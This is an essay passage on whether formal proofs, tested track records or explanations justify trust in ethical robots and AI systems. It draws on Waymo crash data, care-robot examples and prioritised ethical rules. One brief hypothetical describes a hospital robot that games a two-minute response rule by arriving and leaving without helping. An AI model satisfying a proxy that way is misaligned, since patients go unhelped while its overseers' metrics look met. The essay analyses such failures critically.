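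Most people who recommend proof also want the machine to be understandable to someone. Bringsjord and colleagues promise overseers explanations in ordinary English, and choose a style of proof that resembles human reasoning instead of a common automated style that few people can read. Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, argue against judging a machine by whether its moral responses could pass for a person's. They prefer verifying a system that its designers have made transparent and that represents its norms explicitly. Fisher, Dennis and Winfield, who do much of the verification work, also ask for transparency, and their paper with Bremner on the Asimov robot has both "transparent" and "verifiable" in its title.

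Tegmark and Omohundro come closest to the unqualified view that proof is enough. They write that "the only absolutely trustable information comes from mathematical proof", because a clever adversary can manufacture any other kind of evidence. They also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a hostile machine may find. This is right in principle for a computer with finitely many states, since one could prove any true safety property by checking every state. But such a proof might be far too long for anyone to find, so engineers who have failed to find one cannot conclude that the system is unsafe. Tegmark and Omohundro also write about keeping control of machines that could threaten humanity, and don't discuss what a hospital owes a patient's family.

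Dalrymple and colleagues say that the world model should ideally be interpretable, even if the AI is not. They also mention that a specification might require the ability to offer explanations. Engineers would then have to prove that the AI can explain itself, so explanation would no longer be an alternative to proof. Even the firmest advocates of proof therefore need somebody to understand the specification, the world model and the checker, though they don't require anyone to understand the AI itself.

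### A wrong or disputed specification

A perfect proof does not protect against a bad specification, as the smart home that refused to evacuate during a fire showed. Dennis and Fisher also raise the harder case in which people disagree about what the machine should do. In the best-known trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. People give different answers, which change with small changes to the story. If people cannot agree on the right choice, engineers cannot write a specification that requires it. They can still prove that a machine takes the least bad option according to a stated theory, but anyone who rejects the theory has no reason to be reassured.

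Specifications also go wrong when engineers replace something hard to define with something easy to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in for harm may match people's judgements in normal conditions but stop matching them once a capable system optimises for it. For example, if a hospital required its robot to reach every caller within two minutes, the robot could comply by coming to the door and leaving immediately, without helping the caller.

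The best reply is that most other ways of making a machine safe share these difficulties, because they also require someone to define what it should aim at. With a written specification, outsiders can at least read and challenge that definition. Dalrymple and colleagues think this would make democratic oversight easier. They add that AI systems could criticise proposed specifications, or search for cases in which two specifications give different results.

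Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, make a similar case for writing ethical priorities down. They propose using explicit, machine-checkable ethical properties both while training an AI and when it chooses actions. Two institutions could then use the same reasoning program with different priorities, and anyone could see where those priorities differ. When the priorities don't decide a case, the program reports this instead of making an arbitrary choice.

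This is a good reply about mistakes, because people can find and correct them in a document they can read. It is weaker on moral disagreement, which Drechsler and Plump concede that formalisation can expose but cannot settle. A family might see from the specification exactly how the ward weighs urgency against waiting time and still think the weighting unjust.

### Correct reasoning from wrong labels

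Drechsler and Plump's program works much like Ethan, the agent that chose landing sites for an unmanned aircraft. It receives possible actions already labelled with the ethical properties they would violate. Each property has a numbered priority. The program compares the gravest violations first, and the highest priority at which two actions differ decides between them. A few properties can be absolute, but none of those matters here.

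In one example, an assistant advising someone on a decision could steer them with misleading emotional pressure, or it could set out the facts, make a recommendation and leave the choice to them. If the options are labelled correctly, the pressure violates respect for autonomy (priority 70) and the rule against manipulation (priority 60), while the honest option violates neither. The options tie at every priority above 70, and the honest option wins at 70 because it respects autonomy.

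But some other component has to read the conversation and decide that certain words amount to emotional pressure. Drechsler and Plump point out that if it classifies manipulation as harmless, the decision can be formally correct and still inappropriate. Suppose that it makes this mistake. The two options now have identical labels, and the program reports that it cannot choose between them, which may at least bring in a person. Now suppose also that the facts in the honest option include something private about one of the user's relatives. Privacy has priority 40:

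| Property | Priority | Emotional pressure, correctly labelled | Emotional pressure, mislabelled | Honest advice with a private detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for autonomy | 70 | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
| Non-manipulation | 60 | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
| Privacy | 40 | satisfied | satisfied | violated |

With the wrong labels, the first difference is at priority 40, so the program chooses to manipulate the user. It has followed its specification exactly, and a proof that it always does so would still be valid.

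Drechsler and Plump's program needs no special rule to tell good persuasion from bad, because the component that supplies the labels already separates the two. They present this as an advantage, but it means that the hardest moral judgement in the example is made outside the part that engineers can verify. Baum, Hermanns and Speith base their case for explanation on the related point that real machines always act on imperfect information.

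Advocates of proof can reply that engineers should make the labels reliable too. Tegmark and Omohundro call for provably valid sensors and suggest checking several sensors against one another. Dalrymple and colleagues give the arithmetic for redundant parts. If two detectors each miss one case in 100, and their failures are independent, both will miss only one case in 10,000.

That works well for a battery gauge but is much less convincing for manipulation, because two programs trained on similar conversations will probably fail on similar wording rather than independently. People also disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, so there is no agreed standard for testing the detectors.

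### Assumptions that fail in use

Even with a good specification and accurate labels, a proof about outcomes depends on a model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues show how quickly small errors in the model can add up. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If engineers prove that the machine meets its specification in the model for n steps, it will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a robot that makes 1,000 decisions a day, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a model error each time, this lower bound is about 90% for one day and just under 50% for a week. The robot's actual reliability may be much higher.

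Some critics think the problem extends to physics itself. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worries that a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues have a good answer, which is that existing theories are extremely accurate in some domains and a specification can require the machine to stay within them. In any case, a care robot is much more likely to fail because of ordinary conditions, such as a wet floor, than because of a change in physical theory.

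People are harder to model than floors. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that engineers list a range of things a person might do and prove that the robot is safe in every case, rather than try to predict exactly what the person will do. For the Asimov robot, the list would include a person suddenly swerving towards danger. But there might be nothing useful the robot could do that is safe against everything a person could conceivably do, so engineers would still have to decide which human behaviour to leave off the list.

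The main way to address this gap is run-time monitoring, in which a separate program checks the machine as it runs and reacts when an assumption or a requirement fails. One case study in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* is of a spacecraft that catches debris with a robotic arm. Researchers wrote 20 requirements for it, including where the gripper makes contact and how much force it applies. The monitors could detect faults that the researchers deliberately introduced. The experiments also showed that some requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation did not match what the physical hardware could do.

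Monitoring matters most for machines that go on learning after engineers have verified them. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, argues that checking such machines before deployment is not enough and proposes that the machines also check themselves. The designer specifies a sequence of events that triggers a check, a property that should then hold for a certain time, and a countermeasure to take if it doesn't. The countermeasure may replace part of the machine's program.

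*The “big red button” is too late* proposes putting an ethical layer between a robot's hardware and the rest of its software. The layer would test the robot's decisions in a simulated world, with a minimal shutdown mechanism as a backup. The paper ranks this approach below verifying an explicit ethical architecture.

A monitor can detect only what somebody has set it to detect. Costantini quotes the view that specifying what to monitor is the biggest bottleneck in putting such systems to use, so monitoring involves some of the same difficulty as writing a specification. The machine also needs a safe way to respond to an alarm. Dalrymple and colleagues note that nobody can simply disable the controller of a moving car, which needs a trustworthy backup system to bring it to a safe state. A robot halfway through lifting a patient out of bed needs a similar backup.

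### Components too large to verify

Many robots recognise people and objects with neural networks. A neural network computes its output through many simple units, whose settings come from training rather than from a programmer. In one common design, each unit either passes on its input or outputs zero. Proving something about every possible input may require considering every combination of active and inactive units, and 50 units allow about a million billion combinations. Verification tools can rule out many of these without checking each one, but large language models have billions of adjustable numbers.

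Deciding what to prove is also a problem. Nobody can define in terms of pixels what a patient in distress looks like, so engineers often prove a local property, for example that every image sufficiently similar to a given one receives the same label. This protects the robot against some kinds of interference, but it doesn't show that the original label was right.

By 2026 researchers were verifying neural networks with narrow jobs. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables and uses neural networks to divide sonar images into labelled regions. Researchers have applied verification to those networks and to aspects of the vehicle's overall control loop. In October 2026, though, Drechsler and Plump said that verifying the internals of general-purpose language models is, in general, "unrealistic with current techniques". They recommend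 specifying the parts around the model, such as its use of tools and memory and its most safety-critical decisions.

The best answer to the difficulty of verifying large neural networks is to verify limits on what the whole system does. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that engineers can define safety for a self-driving car even if they cannot define what it would mean for its object detector to be correct. A small verified program can stand between a network and the motors and block any movement that breaks a speed or distance limit, however the network chose it. Tegmark and Omohundro go further and expect that most of the powerful AI programs people deploy with proofs will not be neural networks. In their view, networks are valuable because they learn well, and another AI could turn what a network has learned into an ordinary program that engineers can verify.

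No one has yet done this for anything like a general-purpose language model. But a verified barrier is practical for limits that simple instruments can measure. It could stop a robot from driving into a patient, but not from talking a patient into refusing treatment, because the barrier would need another network to recognise that. Dalrymple and colleagues' sketch of a household robot has the same weakness. The robot would run on models that combine vision and language, and its specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans". They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that neither harm nor causation is easy to define formally.

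### What cheaper proofs change

For a long time, the obvious objection to relying on proofs was the effort they took. Tegmark and Omohundro call the effort put into seL4, the verified core of an operating system, gargantuan. In late 2025, the newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* reported how often off-the-shelf language models could write a program and prove that it met a formal specification. They succeeded on 27% of tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus, a verification tool for the programming language Rust, and 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verification.

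In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source code libraries, in work Anthropic did with the company Theorem. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Claude turned these tests into proofs that cover every input up to a set size, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

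Claude has written 180 million lines of proofs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they establish that 239 test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs cover inputs under 64 megabytes and a model of a Linux computer with a RISC-V processor. They average about 750,000 lines per program, so the argument for checking proofs without reading them now has a large practical application.

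For ordinary code, proofs that are easier to produce narrow the gap that comes from size. They could also close the smaller gap between the Asimov robot's program and the model that the checker examined, because Claude's proofs are about compiled code, the form in which a processor runs a program. They do nothing comparable for neural networks. Engineers might prove that the software running a network never crashes, but that proof could hold whether the network recognises distressed patients or ignores them.

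The gaps between labels and reality, and between assumptions and conditions in use, remain as wide as before. The no-crash proofs hold only for a model of the machine. Their specification was also unusually easy, because everybody agrees that a program shouldn't crash. There is no comparably simple specification for what a robot should do when two patients call at once.

Making proofs easier to produce could indirectly help with specifications, since engineers could check a robot against thousands of scenarios with an obvious right answer, like the fire in the smart home. It could also give false comfort, since an AI could easily prove that a robot that never settles on any task has the three Asimov properties.

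### Where an explanation would help

Explanations could help most with mistakes in the specification. Suppose the smart home had explained that it wasn't evacuating because the lights use electricity. Anyone in the house would have realised that something was wrong with the rules, even if they would never have spotted it by reading them. The home could have given the same explanation in a simulated fire, before anyone moved in. Explanations help less when people disagree about values. A family that objects to the ward's priorities will learn exactly what they object to, which may help them complain but doesn't show who is right.

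When a label is wrong, a person's chance of catching the error depends on what else they can see. If the care robot tells the daughter that it left because her father's call wasn't urgent, she can look at him and know that the robot is mistaken. The user of the manipulative assistant would find the error harder to catch, because people often don't notice when someone is manipulating them, and an accurate explanation from Drechsler and Plump's program would list the rule against manipulation as satisfied. A colleague who read the conversation might catch the error, but the explanation would probably make someone with no other evidence more inclined to accept the act.

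Explanations usually come too late when an assumption fails in use. If the floor is wet and the robot begins to slide, a monitor has to react at once. Afterwards, an explanation can help investigators find the assumption that failed. Costantini wants agents to be able to explain themselves partly for this purpose, so that people can correct faults and establish who is accountable, but a good log might serve investigators just as well.

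Large learned components are the hardest case for explanation as well as for proof. A program made of explicit rules can explain a decision by citing the same rules that engineers verified. But a language model's explanation comes from the same network that nobody could verify, so people need separate evidence that the explanation is true.

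## The case that a tested record is enough

When engineers cannot prove that a system behaves well and nobody can vouch for its explanations, people can still count how often it goes wrong. Some philosophers think a careful count is enough to justify trust. On their view, the hospital would need to show the patient's daughter only the results of a trial in which robots like this one answered many thousands of calls. If the results were good enough, she would be justified in trusting the robot.

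### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The usual example is medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Relying on plausible explanations, on the other hand, has harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from patients with breast cancer, because in theory this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false.

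The philosopher Alex John London applied this history to AI in 2019. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) summarises his argument. Where nobody understands the underlying causes well, hospitals should prefer the more accurate system even if nobody can explain its outputs, because a less accurate one will leave some patients undiagnosed and send others for needless tests. Doctors often cannot explain their own decisions well either. London's conditions are that regulators allow a system to do only the specific tasks on which researchers have tested it, and that hospitals keep checking it afterwards.

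The argument is weaker where people understand the causes. London accepts that structural engineers should be able to say why a bridge will stand. A robot that follows a few explicit rules resembles the bridge, because its engineers know exactly how it chooses. A neural network that judges from a patient's voice whether a call is urgent is more like lithium, because people don't fully understand how it works.

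Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that people who ask for an interpretable algorithm usually want something else, such as a justified decision or one that doesn't discriminate, and should pursue that aim directly. For example, a hospital can check whether a robot neglects older patients by comparing how long patients of different ages wait, without looking inside the program.

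Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, agrees only in part. He thinks the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. A program that classifies moles as malignant or harmless doesn't need to explain its results, because a positive result only leads to a biopsy and dermatologists themselves struggle to say what they look for. A refused loan does need an explanation, so Robbins would keep opaque machine learning out of lending, however accurate it was. A decision to leave a patient who has called for help would presumably need one too. He would still allow a program with hand-written rules to make such decisions, so his objection doesn't apply to the kind of agent that engineers have verified.

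### Computational reliabilism

The most developed version of the view is computational reliabilism, which the philosopher Juan Durán first worked out for computer simulations. Reliabilism is an older theory on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends it to algorithms in general and contrasts two definitions of justification:

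- By transparency: a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm arrived at it, and the person has reasons to believe that the algorithm really did arrive at it that way.
- By reliability: a person is justified in believing the output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time, and to achieve this its makers must have specified, coded and maintained it using various "reliability indicators".

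Durán uses "true" to mean roughly "adequate for the purpose at hand". A robot's movements are neither true nor false, so to apply the definition to the ward we have to treat the robot's decision as a claim, such as "this call isn't urgent".

The second definition doesn't require the person to know anything about the algorithm. Suppose two daughters read identical brochures about two robots, only one of which is reliable. Under this definition, the daughter with the reliable robot is justified in believing its outputs and the other is not, although they have the same evidence. The definition nearly erases the distinction between justified trust, for which a person has good reasons, and well-grounded trust, which is placed in something that really is trustworthy. It also doesn't help a hospital choose between the robots unless the hospital can tell which one is reliable.

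That is the purpose of the indicators, which Durán divides into three types:

1. Technical performance. This includes accuracy, error rates, the handling of data and how well the system copes with changed conditions. Past failures count against a way of working. One case is Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses after inadequate software testing, and which had no backup mechanism to prevent them.
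2. Scientific practice. This concerns how far the algorithm incorporates established concepts, theories and expert knowledge.
3. Social scrutiny. Other people test, debate and try to replicate the results. When researchers used a system called BenevolentAI to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19, other doctors warned that it could expose some patients to other viruses. The researchers largely accepted the warning, and further laboratory tests supported their belief in the drug.

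Durán mentions formal verification under both of the first two types. A proof about a robot is therefore one piece of evidence for its reliability, alongside trial results and expert criticism. This suits the limited scope of such proofs. For example, the proof that the Asimov robot orders its tasks correctly doesn't cover its predictions of where people will walk, but a trial can test those predictions.

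Durán concedes that the theory's indicators can conflict, and leaves their order and weight for later work. A hospital couldn't use the theory as it stands to decide whether to trust a robot with an excellent proof but mediocre trial results.

### High accuracy without justification

Durán's main example is a program that has an impressive record but should not be believed. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. They used more than 1,850 photographs, about 1,120 of them showing people with no convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Durán takes this to mean that it classified about 95% of the faces correctly, but the score is the probability that the network ranks a random photograph from the criminal group above a random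 one from the other group. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

Durán argues that nobody is justified in believing that a man is a criminal on the basis of this network's output. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network's two categories have no connection with what psychologists and criminologists know about crime. Developers can also produce high accuracy by selecting their data and tuning the network's settings. The network therefore does well on some technical measures but fails on scientific practice.

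Durán also claims that transparency would give the wrong answer here. If someone showed that the network had relied on the distance between a man's eyes and the curve of his mouth, the belief would count as justified under the first definition. This seems unfair to defenders of transparency, because most people who learned that the network relied on such features would stop believing its results. He grants in a footnote that a supporter of explainable AI could make a similar reply.

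The example also gives some support to the other side. To judge whether an algorithm fits established knowledge, experts need to know something about what it uses. In this case they knew that its only input was faces. A network trained on everything in a hospital's records might rely on something just as irrelevant, and without some transparency the experts might never find out.

### How long a record has to be

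Bringsjord and colleagues objected to testing because a program can pass every test and then fail on the next case. Statistics cannot rule out such a failure, but they can put an upper bound on how often one is likely to happen.

Suppose a fleet of driverless cars covers n miles without a death. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−rn). By the usual standard, we reject any rate that would make this record less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the 95% upper bound on the death rate is about 3/n.

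In the mid-2010s, about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show that its death rate was lower, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. If one person died, the distance required would rise to about 435 million miles.

The same rule applies on the ward. If human staff make a serious mistake on one call in 10,000, the robot has to answer 30,000 calls without a serious mistake before the hospital can say with 95% confidence that it does better. At 50 calls a day per robot, that would take one robot 600 days, or ten identical robots in similar wards 60 days.

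### The record of a driverless fleet

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in the United States, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company publishes a comparison with human drivers:

| Crashes per million miles | Driverless cars | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
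| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo puts the first reduction at 55 crashes, which implies its cars had about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. Crashes that injured pedestrians were down by 93%, and those that injured cyclists by 86%.

The human figures come from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas. They exclude freeways and give more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drive most. Crashes count regardless of fault. The company adjusts for human drivers' unreported crashes only in the last row of the table, so the other two rows probably understate human crash rates. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, describes the method and covers the first 56.7 million miles. Outsiders can download the data and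 repeat the calculation.

This is strong evidence that the taxis injure fewer people than average drivers do on the same streets. But the average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the cars' advantage over a sober, attentive driver may be smaller. The evidence about deaths is weaker, because the table combines deaths with serious injuries. Even if no one had died, 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million in the calculation above.

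Results for single cities show why the amount of driving matters. In three of the five areas, the taxis had no crash that caused a serious injury or death, which Waymo reports as a 100% reduction in each. The 3/n rule gives very different bounds for them:

| Area | Miles driven | Upper bound on serious crashes per million miles | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
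| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

By this measure, the cars are clearly safer than human drivers in Los Angeles. In Atlanta, they could have a higher rate than human drivers and still have produced the same clean record with a little luck.

Waymo itself doesn't treat the record as enough. The company says its crash figures are not meant to establish whether its cars are "safe enough". It decides that before deployment with a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It then uses the record to check that its methods were sound. This is close to computational reliabilism, which treats a record as one indicator among several.

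### Updates that reset the record

Strictly speaking, a record is evidence only about the software that produced it. Waymo assesses each software release before approving it, so its 271.3 million miles combine the records of successive versions.

Hatherley (2025) explains in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that systems that learn from data make this problem worse. Their performance can decline even if nobody changes them, because the world stops resembling their training data. A hospital may replace its records software, for example, or people with different illnesses may move into the area. Developers respond by retraining the system, but small changes in training, even presenting the same examples in a different order, can have large effects on what it does. A doctor might enter identical symptoms before and after an update, get two different diagnoses, and have no way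 to tell whether the system has improved. Hatherley calls this "update opacity".

A reliabilist can answer that reliability is a propensity, not just a record of past results. Durán defines it as what the algorithm would usually do across a suitable range of cases. The record is evidence of that propensity, and so is the way developers build and test each new version. If the same careful process has produced many good versions, that is a reason to expect the next one to be good. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) adds that developers should report how stable a system's performance is across updates.

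The makers can also build a new record, and for common harms this is quick. Quartz (2026) put the fleet's total at over 220 million miles in March, so the fleet drove roughly 50 million in the following three months. If a new version caused no serious injuries, less than a month of driving at that pace would be enough to show that its rate was below the human rate. Showing the same for deaths would take more than a year, by which time there would probably be another version. Evidence that any single version causes few deaths must therefore come mostly from the makers' testing, which is much harder for outsiders to examine than a list of crashes.

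Hatherley also objects that retesting can show an improvement on average and still miss new mistakes. Suppose the old version of a system handles 90 out of 100 cases correctly and the new one handles 93. The new version might correct nine of the old one's ten mistakes but fail on six cases the old one got right. Nurses who had learned when to rely on the robot would now be wrong about those six. Developers can measure this with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Here it is 84 out of 90, or 93%. A reliabilist can accept the score as another indicator, but the nurses can't tell from it which six cases have changed.

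### Situations missing from the record

Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, and cars slowed down on the highway. Buijsman uses the case to show how hard it is to anticipate an opaque system's mistakes without extensive testing. Grote, Genin and Sullivan observe more generally, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, that models with impressive accuracy in training often fail in unexpected ways in real use.

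No record covers every condition. Waymo notes that its cities get no appreciable snow, and Quartz reports analysts' concern that the taxis drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo's record is therefore little evidence of how its taxis would drive on a country road in a blizzard.

The natural reply is to use a system only where it has a record. Durán accepts that an algorithm may be only locally reliable. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments and had some success in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to local doctors' best judgement. Restricting use works well for snow, because a taxi company can check the forecast and keep its cars at home, but less well for the moon, because nobody would have listed it as an unusual driving condition.

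A reliabilist can also point to simulations and proofs. Simulations can expose a car to dangers it has never met on the road. A proof covers every combination of inputs in its model, however rare, so it adds most where the record has the least data. But neither method would have caught the mistake about the moon unless someone had thought to include the moon or a simulation had produced it by chance.

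Rare failures are also less reassuring in machines than in people. The 3/n rule assumes that failures are independent, which is roughly true of human drivers because they make mistakes for separate reasons. Cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake on the same night, so a fleet could drive hundreds of millions of miles without a death and then have several at once.

### What counts as an ethical success

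An organisation has to decide which outcomes to count before it can build a record. Most people agree that crashes are bad, so a taxi company can count those. It is much harder to say what a hospital should count as a success when its robot leaves one patient to attend to another.

Even a prediction can be accurate for one purpose and wrong for another. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die rated people with asthma as low risk. The data supported this, because hospitals usually gave those patients intensive care and most survived. The rating correctly forecast what would happen under normal care, but using it to decide who could safely go without intensive care could have been fatal. Durán uses the case to argue that good technical performance and scientific grounding, even together, are not enough for reliability.

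People also have to decide whose outcomes to compare. Robbins notes that the program for classifying moles outperforms dermatologists overall but does badly on patients with dark skin. Hatherley points out that a system may be more reliable than a doctor across a whole population but less reliable for one group or disease, and that there may be no obvious reason to prefer either comparison.

Reliabilists have two good replies. First, they can count the failures that everyone recognises. The hospital could record how many urgent calls went unanswered, how long each group of patients waited, and how many complaints an independent panel upheld. Second, their rivals need a standard for explanations as much as reliabilists need one for specifications, because an explanation only helps people judge a decision if they have some idea of what would make it acceptable.

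These replies don't cover the contested cases. Suppose half the families think the robot should always go to the patient in greatest danger, and the other half think nobody should wait more than ten minutes. The two groups would then calculate different success rates from the same month of service. Durán would leave such questions to debate among the people concerned, as part of social scrutiny. That is sensible, but the debate would set the standard for measuring the robot's reliability, and no amount of successful service could settle it.

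Buijsman also distinguishes being justified in believing a system's outputs from being justified in using the system to make decisions about people. Reliabilism is mainly a theory of belief. A good record might entitle the daughter to believe that the robot usually makes the right choice, but the hospital would still have to justify acting on those choices without telling her why.

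## The case that verified conduct must also be explained

Supporters of proofs and supporters of records both want to know how often a machine will behave well. Baum and colleagues are more concerned with what people can reasonably conclude when it seems to behave badly. They argue that even a machine that works exactly as its makers intended will sometimes seem to misbehave, because no machine has all the facts. People then need more than a guarantee of good behaviour to keep trusting it.

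### The argument from imperfect information

The argument has six steps:

1. Moral principles for machines concern the world as it is, not as the machine takes it to be.
2. A machine knows only part of what is true.
3. A correctly built machine will therefore sometimes do the wrong thing, or do the right thing for reasons that nobody watching can see.
4. An observer who sees only the behaviour cannot tell either of these from a defect.
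5. An observer who cannot tell them apart is not justified in continuing to trust the machine.
6. Justified trust therefore requires something besides moral constraints, and an explanation can supply it.

Baum and colleagues state the first three steps but leave the next two largely implicit. Speith's doctoral thesis, *Building Bridges for Better Machines* (2023), develops the same framework and comes closer to stating them. Speith writes that when a machine's behaviour seems immoral from the outside, people need to be able to distinguish malfunction from proper behaviour. Baum and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a case where even experts found it very hard to understand what a complex system was doing, and where people needed to distinguish deliberate misconduct from a fault.

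The reason for the first step is that laws and social norms usually concern what happens in the world, not what the agent knows. Suppose a ward has a rule that nobody leaves a dying patient. A nurse who leaves one after misreading a monitor has broken the rule, even if nobody blames her. Speith points out that Asimov's laws are also about the world. The engineers who verified a version of those laws proved instead that the robot's choices fitted its own calculations.

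A ward could instead use the "subjective" principles that Speith allows for, which take effect when the machine gives some condition at least a set probability. For example, a rule might require the robot to answer a call if it calculates at least a 5% chance that the patient is dying. The robot can follow this rule perfectly without knowing whether the patient is dying. If all the ward's rules were like this, a correctly built robot would never break one. But the patient's daughter doesn't know what probabilities the robot has calculated, so its behaviour could still look wrong to her. The argument therefore still holds in a weaker form, which needs only the premise that good behaviour can look like bad behaviour.

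### How the care robot decides

In Baum and colleagues' example, hallways connect the three patients' rooms to a charging station. The robot uses one unit of energy for each unit of distance, and once it starts charging, it doesn't stop until the battery is full. It knows where it is, how much charge it has and who has called, but not what the caller wants, which could be anything from a glass of water to resuscitation. It has only a probability for each possible task. The designers withhold the actual task because patients who could mark their own calls as urgent would be tempted to do so every time.

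When a call comes, the robot can answer it or charge. Programmers often handle such choices by scoring the possible outcomes, weighting each score by its probability, and having the machine pick the option with the highest total. Baum and colleagues think this is not good enough. A robot beside a patient who needs resuscitation might calculate that it will save more lives by charging now, if enough emergencies are likely later. Some ethicists would say that it must save the patient in front of it. Others might accept this reasoning, but Baum and colleagues expect even them to oppose building such a robot, because it would lose people's trust.

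They therefore add a "deontic filter", which removes any option that the principles forbid. The care robot's filter has three rules:

- If the call is high priority, the robot must answer it.
- If the call is low priority and the robot hasn't enough charge to deal with it and get back to the charging station, it must charge.
- Otherwise, it may do either.

The robot doesn't know the priority of the call, so it cannot apply the filter and then choose the most useful option left. Baum and colleagues replace this procedure with a graph of arguments. The robot first lists every case consistent with what it knows and creates an argument for each principle that applies in that case. The strength of an argument is the probability of the case multiplied by the weight of the principle. For each option, the robot then adds up the strengths of the arguments and the option's expected usefulness for the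 robot's ordinary job. It chooses the option with the highest total.

Baum and colleagues give no figures for the ward, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the father calls when the battery is low. The robot could fetch him water and still reach the charging station, but if it helped him out of his chair, it would run out of power before getting there.

| What the father might need | Probability | What the robot may do | Weight of the principle | Strength of the argument |
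|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resuscitation | 0.05 | Answer only | 100 | 5 for answering |
| Help out of a chair | 0.60 | Charge only | 10 | 6 for charging |
| A glass of water | 0.35 | Either | None applies | 0 |

If the expected usefulness is 3 for answering and 4 for charging, the totals are 5 + 3 = 8 for answering and 6 + 4 = 10 for charging, so the robot leaves.

The daughter could learn from the stored graph that the robot had estimated a 5% chance of an emergency and a 60% chance of a task that would have left it stranded. Anyone with the same figures can redo the calculation and predict what the robot would do in other circumstances. For example, with everything else unchanged, it would have answered if the chance of an emergency had been above 7%.

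She could also make the less welcome discovery that usefulness can outweigh the moral arguments. If the chance of an emergency had been 6.5%, the moral arguments would have favoured answering by 6.5 to 6, but the robot would still have left because charging was more useful. Baum and colleagues accept such results. In their own example, one option has moral support of 18 and usefulness of 3, while another has 10 of each. The first wins by 21 to 20, but a small increase in the second option's usefulness would reverse the result. They add the two quantities because they think of reasons as forces that push an agent towards an option, though they say they haven't finally decided whether this is right. Their alternative was to apply the moral test first, but then a negligible difference in moral support could rule out a far more useful option.

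### What the daughter can tell from the corridor

The daughter sees the robot turn round at the door. With the figures above, any of the following could be true:

- Her father wanted help out of his chair, and the robot was required to leave.
- He wanted water, and the robot was free to leave.
- He needed resuscitation. Leaving him was wrong, although the robot calculated correctly from what it knew.
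- A programmer had typed 10 instead of 100 as the weight for emergencies. The robot would have left even if it had put the chance of an emergency at 40%.

She can find out what her father wanted by going into the room, but the weight could be mistyped whatever he wanted. If he only wanted water, everyone might conclude that the robot was working well, and the mistake would remain until a real emergency. A technician who saw the weights in an explanation could notice the mistake straight away.

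The daughter might object to the correct weights too. Under them, a 6% chance that her father is dying counts for no more than a 60% chance that the robot will be stranded. An explanation would then have shown her that the robot was working as intended and given her a reason not to want it near her father.

Baum and colleagues concede that, with this design, engineers could not prove that the robot will attempt a rescue whenever there is the slightest hope of saving a life, because a more likely case can outweigh an unlikely emergency. They say their system may not be verifiably ethical, but its behaviour is always justifiable. For autonomous weapons and trading systems, they would let the filter override everything else, even if the machine might then sometimes have no permitted option and stop.

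Engineers could still prove quite a lot about such a robot. In the invented example, let p be the probability of an emergency. The worst case for the patient is that every other possibility requires the robot to charge. It then answers if

100p + 3 > 10(1 − p) + 4,

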